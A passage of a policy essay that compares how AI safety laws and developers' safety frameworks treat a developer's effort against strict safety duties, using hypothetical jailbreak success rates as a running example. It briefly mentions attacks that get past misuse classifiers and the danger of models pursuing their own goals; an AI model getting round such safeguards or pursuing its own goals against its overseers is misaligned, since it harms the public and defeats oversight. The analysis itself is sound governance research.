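This proposal relies heavily on liability after the event. Shavell showed that such liability is a weak deterrent for a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic thought its plan should appeal even to people who doubted the risks, since they could decline to guard against them "at their own peril", though most of the harm would fall on other people.

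Wiener accepted much of this in August. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups behind the bill, and his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) gives the sponsors' reasons. The amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout, because models can behave in unexpected ways, nobody can foresee every harm, and reasonable care was already the most common standard in injury law. They also removed the penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

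By replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," the August amendment turned a duty about the state of the evidence on a model into a duty about the developer's effort. Suppose the best tests in existence leave serious doubt about whether a model is dangerous. The developer can't give reasonable assurance while that doubt remains, but it may well have taken reasonable care by running those tests.

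Brookings judged that assurance was probably a more demanding standard than reasonable care but had less legal precedent, as courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. It expected the change from assurance to reasonable care to reduce rigour and increase legal certainty. The gain in certainty is easy to overstate, because centuries of cases about carts and factories give a developer very little guidance on how many jailbreaks a reasonable company would tolerate.

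### What stayed strict in SB 1047

In the final version of the bill that the California Legislature passed, some duties did not depend on how hard a developer tried. The bill required a developer to assess whether its model could cause critical harm and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer also had to ensure that its protocol was implemented as written and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

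Another clause came close to setting a strict condition for release. It forbade a developer to release a model, or to use it for much beyond training and evaluation, "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The clause did not mention care, so a developer that had done everything right but still had a dangerous model would have had to withhold it.

The strictness of this ban depended on how courts read the word "unreasonable". A court could have decided that 12 successes in 1,000 were a reasonable risk, because no competent developer could do better that year and the model was very useful. It could equally have decided that the risk was unreasonable because the developer could wait. The bill passed without specifying which comparison to make, so it left open whether the ban was another duty of effort, as on the first reading, or nearly strict, as on the second.

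The bill was clearer about how to judge care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols for similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. All of these were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer in court without giving it a safe harbour. The same wording limited a danger of Choi's customary-care test, which is that a dozen companies with equally flawed models could each cite the others' practices as a defence.

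Penalties were modest. The Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10m and $30m for a $100m training run. He could also sue for damages. Brookings thought the need to show harm or imminent risk significantly weakened the bill.

By contrast, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to stop a release before anyone was hurt. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only where conduct threatens irreparable injury. In a second letter, of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) still called this power "a vector for overreach", although it now believed that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Keeping the injunction while restricting the fine seems right, because a developer can then be excused from a fine for past conduct without being allowed to continue it. However, a developer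 had up to 30 days after first using or releasing a model to submit its statement of compliance, so the Attorney General might well have learned of a problem only after the model was out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly to its scope rather than to strict safety duties (Newsom, 2024). The bill covered models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and he argued that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not discuss reasonable care, and he wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

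### SB 53 and the good-faith excuse

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It has neither the ban on unreasonable risk nor the general duty of care. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500m, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage. The framework must describe the developer's approach to a list of topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, but the developer must comply with the framework it has written.

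Legislators added the duty to comply late in the process. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the duty as writing, implementing and publishing a protocol, and the words "comply with" were in the text by September. Most of the other changes favoured developers. Legislators dropped a plan for annual outside audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m. They also exempted developers' good-faith statements from the ban on materially false or misleading statements, provided the statements were reasonable in the circumstances.

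In the enacted text of SB 53, the good-faith exemption applies only to the subdivision on false and misleading statements, and it requires the developer's belief to have been reasonable as well as sincere. A developer that misses its own standard therefore can't use the exemption by pleading that it tried. The penalty section lists failure to comply with one's own framework as a separate violation, without any reference to intent, care or good faith.

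Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model until fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed. Because of a software fault, the final test records no successful attacks, when the true rate is 12 in 1,000. The developer releases the model and announces that it has met its standard. If it had good reason to trust the software, the exemption protects it from the charge of misleading the public, but not from the charge of breaking its framework.

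The developer broke its framework if it promised to wait until the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, but not if it promised to wait until its tests showed a rate below 1 in 1,000. In the second case, it needs no excuse. A developer that drafts its framework with a lawyer will notice the difference between these wordings.

Effort can also affect enforcement. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue, and may choose not to. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1m per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. In the earlier example, a developer saved $20m by using moderate safeguards instead of strong ones. It would take twenty maximum fines to cancel that saving. SB 53's duty is therefore strict but cheap to break, at least until a court or the public attaches some further consequence to breaking it.

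### When the developer writes the standard

SB 53 holds developers to commitments they write themselves, which gives them more leeway in choosing those commitments than in meeting them. Suppose two developers' safeguards both fail 12 times in 1,000. One developer promised a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the other promised "appropriate mitigations". The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although their models are equally dangerous. This gives companies that want to avoid penalties a strong reason to make vague commitments.

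SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to state their protocols' requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The July version of SB 53 required "specific detail", but the final version requires developers only to describe their approach.

A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Read literally, this rule would let a developer that expects to miss its limit of 1 in 1,000 raise the limit to 15 in 1,000 just before release and tell the public a month later. The developer would have to give a reason, but no official has the power to reject a bad one.

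Supporters of this approach reply that it keeps the rules achievable. In its July letter, Anthropic described safety protocols as "wet clay" and warned that rigid rules could lock the industry into poor practices for years. Developers also know more about their models than any agency does, which was Shavell's reason for preferring liability to regulation in some cases. Another argument for letting developers amend their frameworks is that a company strictly bound by whatever it publishes, with no way to revise it, is safest publishing very little. A developer is more willing to commit to a number if it can correct one that proves unworkable.

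A developer can fairly revise a standard because the test turned out to be flawed or the threat changed, but not because its model failed the standard. SB 53 treats these cases alike. If a developer can change a standard whenever its model fails, the standard is achievable but doesn't constrain the developer.

Anthropic raised this problem in its August letter, writing that transparency by itself could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. SB 53 kept the transparency requirements but added none of these incentives. Its duty to comply penalizes developers for breaking their promises but does not require them to make stronger ones.

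### Fault and fines in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It sets no numerical limit on risk, and "mitigate" leaves open how much risk may remain, so the duty is partly one of effort.

Effort has more influence on fines. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, but only if the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". A developer that took proper care and still fell short has infringed the Act, but the Commission can't fine it for the shortfall.

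The Commission can still act against the model under Article 93, which allows it to request that a developer comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, whether or not the developer was at fault. A developer that deliberately or negligently refuses can then be fined. So in the EU, a careful developer can avoid a fine but still be asked to withdraw its model. This resembles the good-faith clause in the first drafts of SB 1047, and it is the most sensible treatment of effort in any of these laws, because diligence affects what a developer deserves but does not make its model any safer.

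The fault condition may rarely protect developers. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data-protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it knew. If the court takes the same view of the AI Act, a developer whose own test log records 12 successful attacks will struggle to argue that it was not at fault.

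Developers that sign the Code of Practice can use it to demonstrate compliance with these duties under the Act, at least until formal European standards replace it. Other developers must show compliance by other adequate means. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, so it isn't a safe harbour. But the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so signatories can also benefit from their efforts at that stage.

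Under the Code's safety chapter, developers define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and promise to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. This resembles California's approach, but the Commission's AI Office sees the unredacted framework, and the duty to mitigate risk exists independently of the framework. The Commission can therefore find that a developer broke the Act even if it met the weak standard it set for itself, whereas in California meeting that standard counts as compliance.

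The Commission's promise of leniency to signatories in the first year conceded less than it seemed to, because it largely covered powers the Commission did not yet have. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the power to impose fines under Article 101 began only on 2 August 2026, just as the promise expired. Signatories now face the ordinary rules, with the fault condition as their main protection.

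### New York, Illinois and a third California bill

New York, like California, began with a limit on the risk itself and ended up requiring developers to follow their own safety commitments, but it did so in less time. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, forbade a developer to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its maximum fines are $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, down from $10m and $30m in the version legislators passed.

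Illinois's SB 315 uses outside audits, which California had removed from SB 53. Audits help because the evidence of a breach is usually on the developer's own servers, and a strict duty is of little use if nobody outside the company sees that evidence. But an auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its framework will pass a developer that faithfully follows a weak one.

SB 1047 would have given auditors a wider job. They would have had to check compliance with all of the developer's safety duties, including the duties of reasonable care, and so to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic worried that the wording was ambiguous and might draw audits away from the core safety questions. That is a real drawback, because deciding what a sensible developer would have done takes much more judgement than checking a written promise, and the developer pays the auditor.

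California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had state-approved private bodies certify developers' models, and would have given certified developers protection in lawsuits over injuries. Under such a scheme, a certifier decides before release whether the developer has done enough, and anyone later injured has to argue against that decision. How much leeway this gives developers depends on whether a court may reconsider the certifier's decision, for instance when attackers have since found a way around the approved safeguards.

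### How guidance softens a duty to achieve a result

A law that requires a result can turn into a duty of due diligence without being amended. Firms that face a broad requirement ask the regulator what will satisfy it. The regulator can't say what would guarantee safety, so it publishes a list of steps, such as tests to run and documents to keep. Then it publishes an enforcement policy that, understandably, prioritizes firms that ignored the steps. The regulator is then unlikely to pursue a firm that took every step and still missed the result. In practice, it checks whether firms followed the guidance, even though the statute still requires the result.

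The June draft of SB 1047 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. It also told a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance and draft model jury instructions. When drafting the instructions, the agency would have had to consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how carefully the developer had measured the risks. A jury deciding whether a developer had broken the law might therefore have heard more about the developer's effort than about how dangerous its model was.

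The EU's arrangements have moved further in this direction because they are in force. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks, the Code turns this duty into a series of processes, and the Commission then promised to excuse signatories that had not finished putting those processes in place. Each step was reasonable on its own, but together they shifted attention from the level of risk to a developer's progress through a list of commitments.

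It is too early to know how far this will go for AI. SB 1047 never took effect, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only a couple of months. Guidance reduces the uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell showed can push firms towards too little or too much care, and it can raise standards at companies that did not know where to start. The April draft of SB 1047 required developers without an exemption to implement all applicable guidance, which would have made the guidance a strict duty of process.

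Drafters can slow the softening by stating that following the guidance does not settle whether a developer complied. The final SB 1047 did this for reasonable care, and the Code of Practice does it for the AI Act. That keeps the regulator legally free to act against a diligent developer with a dangerous model, though acting will still be awkward if the regulator wrote the steps the developer followed. It is most awkward when the regulator can only impose a fine, because fining a company for an honest failure looks unfair and is harder to defend than ordering it to hold the model back.

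| Law | What is strict | What effort can excuse | Who sets the safety standard | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Implementing the protocol as written; stopping the model after a mistaken exemption | An honest error in claiming the exemption, if reported in time | The developer, under state guidance and a ban on unreasonable risk | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
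| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 (vetoed) | Testing, records, audits, and implementing the protocol as written | Inadequate safeguards, if the developer took reasonable care; the ban on unreasonable risk had no such excuse | The developer, subject to a court's view of care and risk | The same, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Complying with the published framework | A false statement, if made in good faith and reasonable; not a breach of the framework | The developer, which can amend it | $1m per violation |
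| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | Requests to fix, restrict or withdraw a model need no proof of fault | The fine, if the developer was neither negligent nor acting intentionally | The developer under the Code, subject to the Commission's view of the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Complying with the published framework | No general excuse for breaking the framework | The developer | $1m, then $3m |

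## How companies' frameworks treat an unmet standard

California requires a developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so the developer largely decides what counts as a breach when it writes the framework. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has since rewritten the policy so thoroughly that a failure that would once have stopped a release may now only be recorded in a report.

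### The gate in the old policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, matched capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model from theft by most attackers, though not by a state that singled out Anthropic.

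Anthropic could not deploy the model until it had ASL-3 safeguards and had checked that the model didn't need anything stronger. If Anthropic did not meet these requirements, it could use substitutes that were quicker to install, but only if they gave the same assurance. Otherwise it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run it. Anthropic would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

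Doubt also counted against releasing a model. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Under these clauses, effort did not count toward meeting the standard. If the standard had allowed 1 successful attack in 1,000 attempts and testers had succeeded 12 times in 1,000, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back, even after a year of good-faith work.

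But version 2.2 contained no such number. It required Anthropic to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to set a pass mark because the right one depended on factors such as how quickly the company could respond to a successful attack. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decision and could have accepted 12 in 1,000.

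Anthropic could also change the standard with its board's approval. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard to leave out "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic had not yet defined the next set of safeguards, ASL-4, but promised to do so before training or deploying a model that needed it.

Under another footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

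### What version 3 promises instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is built around the problem in that footnote. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on with weak safeguards, the careless companies would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

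Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, keeps this division.

The company plan makes one of the document's firmest promises about biological and chemical weapons that already exist. Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as robust as its current ones, including classifiers (models that screen for dangerous requests and answers) at least as robust as its first generation. Suppose the first classifiers let through 5 attacks in 1,000. A system that let through 12 would breach the promise, however hard Anthropic had worked on it. But if the first classifiers let through 20, a system that let through 12 would keep the promise. Anthropic can therefore meet this standard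 without improving its safeguards as models become more dangerous.

The industry-wide recommendation is closer to a real safety standard. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that access to its model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt, so falling short would not break a promise.

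Anthropic's framework still commits the company to delay in two cases, both described in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it stops believing that it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

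Neither gate applies if even one careless rival is close behind Anthropic. Both gates also require Anthropic to have good evidence about its competitors, and neither applies without it. Anthropic admits that it often won't have that evidence. Under version 2.2, by contrast, doubt about a model led to more safeguards.

The gate for a company in the lead may almost never apply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Neither gate covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

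### Reports, goals and breaches

Anthropic is much stricter with itself about reporting. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits of its models justify that danger. It must give at least 200 employees the unredacted report and tell the public where it has removed material. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, an independent reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine the report and publish an assessment.

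Anthropic may sometimes justify going ahead by arguing that other companies' models already create most of the risk. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. This requirement is a check on Anthropic, but the company can meet it by persuading its own overseers, without making the model any safer.

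Anthropic also promises either to keep its safeguards as a Risk Report describes them or to report noteworthy changes. Corporate lawyers call this "comply or explain". If a report described safeguards that let through 1 attack in 1,000 and the rate later rose to 12 in 1,000, Anthropic could meet this duty by publishing the change. It must also make a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, which is a duty of effort.

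Anthropic has a similar duty when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a "significant effort" to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Anthropic puts its more ambitious plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". It promises to grade its own progress in public and to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it can't reach it. This at least distinguishes revising a standard because it was wrong from revising one because it was inconvenient, a distinction SB 53 doesn't make.

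One of Anthropic's goals was to find, by January 2027, more ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had succeeded by 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run since April. The goal was demanding and the result testable. Anthropic began with only "moderate confidence" of reaching it, so it might well have chosen an easier target if missing the goal had been a breach. However, it wrote the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

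Other goals are easier to meet. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It could do both without making any model safer, though it replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

| Kind of clause | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
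| Gate | No deployment above a threshold without the required safeguards, and no training of models at least as capable without the required security | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or until it matches competitors that all have strong safeguards |
| Strict duty | Withdraw the model or delete its weights if no substitute safeguard is good enough | Keep protections against known biological and chemical weapons at least as robust as before; publish Risk Reports on schedule |
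| Duty of effort | Invest heavily in arguing for regulation if a rival's conduct leads Anthropic to lower its safeguards | Make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard |
| Aim | Reach ASL-3 security by the time models can do software tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | Roadmap goals and the industry-wide recommendations |

Anthropic's non-compliance procedure covers breaches of its policy, but most failures to make a model safe enough no longer count as breaches. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic will investigate, take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action and give its board quarterly updates. If the breach creates a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and "may" tell the public. Anthropic was more open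 in version 2.2 of the policy, where it promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible breaches.

Under both versions of Anthropic's framework, an outside firm checks roughly once a year whether the company followed the main procedures. The check excludes "substantive outcomes", so the firm could find a company fully compliant even if its safeguards don't work.

### The dispute over version 3

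Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change by arguing that rigid commitments can bind a company to the wrong measure and encourage it to follow only the letter of those commitments.

Anthropic's experience gives him some support. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted several shortfalls, two of which would be silly to treat as serious safety failures. It finished one round of tests three days late, and said the delay had made the tests better. It also replaced some placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy with ones it considered stronger, without first amending the policy, as the policy arguably required.

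Another shortfall in the same review is harder to dismiss. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason before answering or choosing the best of several attempts, and a test without them can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic thought the risk of this was low, but here meeting the policy's exact requirements mattered for safety.

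The threshold for automated AI research is a better example for Karnofsky's argument. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set it at a year of AI progress equivalent to about a 1,000-fold increase in computing power, twice the pace of 2018 to 2024. Version 3.0 instead set it at fitting two years of progress from that period into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress.

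Anthropic changed the definition again in version 3.4, because AI might be doing much of the work while overall progress stayed constant. Suppose a year of progress had been equivalent to 9 times more computing power, and would now be equivalent to only 3 times more without AI's help. If AI keeps it at 9, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, because tripling takes two years to reach a factor of 9, but it is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, since the trend might continue without accelerating. A company that had committed to halting development when the first definition was met might have halted at the wrong time.

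All this is a good reason to revise the measure, but a weaker reason to remove the consequences of crossing the threshold, which is the larger change in version 3. Anthropic had already dealt with much of the rigidity in October 2024, when version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, and made the rules for safeguards less prescriptive. By version 2.2, Anthropic had a great deal of freedom in how it judged a model, but it still had to hold the model back if it judged that the model did not meet the standard.

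Karnofsky could reply that this combination is the most tempting to abuse. If a bad assessment stops a release, the people writing it are under pressure to find that the safeguards are adequate. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3 lets Anthropic report that a model is dangerous and release it anyway, which may lead to more honest reports. That would be a real advantage, but the public loses the rule that a bad assessment stops a release.

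Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, objects that few binding commitments remain. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces complaints from Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who explained the SB 1047 amendments. One is that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk.

Version 3.4 supports this objection. Its remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors, and nothing else in the policy obliges Anthropic to stop because a risk is too high, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The objection goes too far only if it includes the reporting duties, which are binding under the policy and stricter than before in several ways.

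Anthropic has since had to apply the new rules to its most serious threshold. In a November 2026 filing for its planned stock-market listing, it said it had met the threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

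Under version 2.2, a model that reached the equivalent threshold needed at least enough security to protect it from theft by states. Anthropic also expected to have to argue in writing that it had reduced the danger from models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.4 lists protection from state-level theft among its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan is to carry out ambitious security research, record and monitor all critical AI development, test the models' behaviour systematically, and publish Risk Reports that outsiders review. Anthropic writes that it "will" do these things, but the policy doesn't require it to delay its next model until they succeed.

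The provision for a company in the lead is unlikely to fill the gap, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark about how close competitors are.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, is more favourable in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI values the Roadmap and the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

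GovAI's argument from honesty depends on whether Anthropic would have broken the old commitments. Anthropic did put ASL-3 safeguards in place under them, and in version 3.4 it describes the policy's role in forcing such work as a past success. So the argument is strongest for the next level of safeguards, such as protection from states, which may be beyond any company for now. A narrower revision could have kept the old commitments for the levels Anthropic knew how to meet.

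A published goal also puts less pressure on a developer than a condition for release does, because the developer can miss the goal and still release its model, with only some embarrassment.

Outside review has already made a difference to self-reporting. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August 2026 report with access to unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported that progress was speeding up by a factor of less than 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models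 had not crossed the threshold.

A second opinion is valuable when so much depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, though METR could say that Anthropic had done so. Zinner also notes that redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models in a broader assessment it published alongside the review. Since Anthropic's decision about the threshold is based on what it expects from future models, the public can't check the most important part of the evidence.

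### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still explicitly bars OpenAI from deploying a "High" model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a "Critical" model, it requires such safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI defines "sufficiently" by a procedure and sets no maximum level of risk. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence on the model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. A model that failed 12 times in 1,000 would pass if these people judged the remaining risk low enough, and the framework contains no figure that an outsider could use to show they were wrong. The framework is strict once they have found the safeguards insufficient, but effort can easily influence that finding,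 because after a year of work everyone involved will be inclined to think the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Suppose OpenAI's standard allowed 1 failure in 1,000 attempts and a rival released an equally dangerous model that failed 100 times in 1,000. OpenAI could accept 12 failures in 1,000, because anyone looking for help with a weapon would use the rival's model anyway.

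That reasoning is somewhat persuasive, and OpenAI's conditions are clearer than those in Anthropic's old footnote. But the reasoning is weaker when the models aren't good substitutes for each other. If OpenAI's model gives much better answers, a few successful attacks on it may be worse than many on the rival's, even though OpenAI's model would look safer by failure rate.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised twice in 2025. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company writes a safety case, and it makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body has found the case adequate. As at OpenAI, the company decides each time what counts as adequate. Google DeepMind also warns that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This clause is looser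 than OpenAI's, since it doesn't require the company to keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's or to announce that it has relaxed a requirement.

All three companies therefore make at least some of their safeguards depend on other developers. Each has a sensible reason, but together these clauses let one careless company weaken everybody's standards. They also leave it unclear who should adopt strong safeguards first. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors, for example, takes effect only after all the relevant ones have strong safeguards.

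### A separate document for the law

Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. It explains in version 3.4 that it wants the policy to focus on the most important measures rather than cover every obligation it faces. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with examples such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 defines it by numbers of deaths and injuries and by dollar amounts.

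Having two documents also gives Anthropic an obvious legal advantage now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Anthropic can put what it is sure of achieving in one and what it hopes to achieve in the other. Mowshowitz also quotes Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first company to do this. Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains nothing binding about models that the company uses only internally. That would be a serious omission, because a model that automates AI research could do much of its damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

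The separation isn't necessarily bad for safety. If California could fine Anthropic for missing any goal on its Roadmap, Anthropic would probably not have published goals it was only moderately confident of reaching. But the separation means that SB 53's duty to comply may apply to a much less demanding document than the one most people read. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader, so a company could still break the law by lying in its voluntary policy.

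### Scoring the texts

In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks on how they identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. SaferAI based its 65 weighted criteria on established risk management principles from industries where failures can kill people.

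The frameworks' scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so each company could improve a lot by borrowing from the others, but even their combined best practices are weak. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The frameworks also lacked systematic ways to look for risks that nobody had thought of yet.

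SaferAI finished this work before Anthropic rewrote its framework as Version 3. The new version should lose points for removing the old conditions for a pause and gain some for its Risk Reports and outside review. Whether its total rises or falls depends on how much weight the rater gives to companies stopping when they miss a standard, and how much to their being candid.

A score for a framework's text also measures only what the company has promised. A developer that commits to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and releases its model at 12 in 1,000 can outscore one that promises "appropriate safeguards" and achieves 1 in 10,000. Such a score also misses what a company does beyond its commitments. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the next model's initial training by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No clause that SaferAI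 could have scored required the delay.

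## Case histories from other industries

AI safety frameworks are too new for anyone to know how their clauses will work over a decade, or under a regulator that is reluctant to excuse anyone. Other industries have had similar clauses for much longer. The closest precedent is the regulation of American car emissions in the 1970s, when Congress set limits that no manufacturer could yet meet and made good faith one of the conditions for getting more time to comply.

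### American car emissions

In the 1960s, federal law set emission limits that existing technology could already meet, which gave carmakers little reason to improve it. As the D.C. Circuit recounted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers in 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 1970 Congress stopped basing the limits on what was feasible. It amended the Clean Air Act so that 1975 models had to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than 1970 models, with the same percentage cut in nitrogen oxides required a year later. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1977), the resulting limits were 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles.

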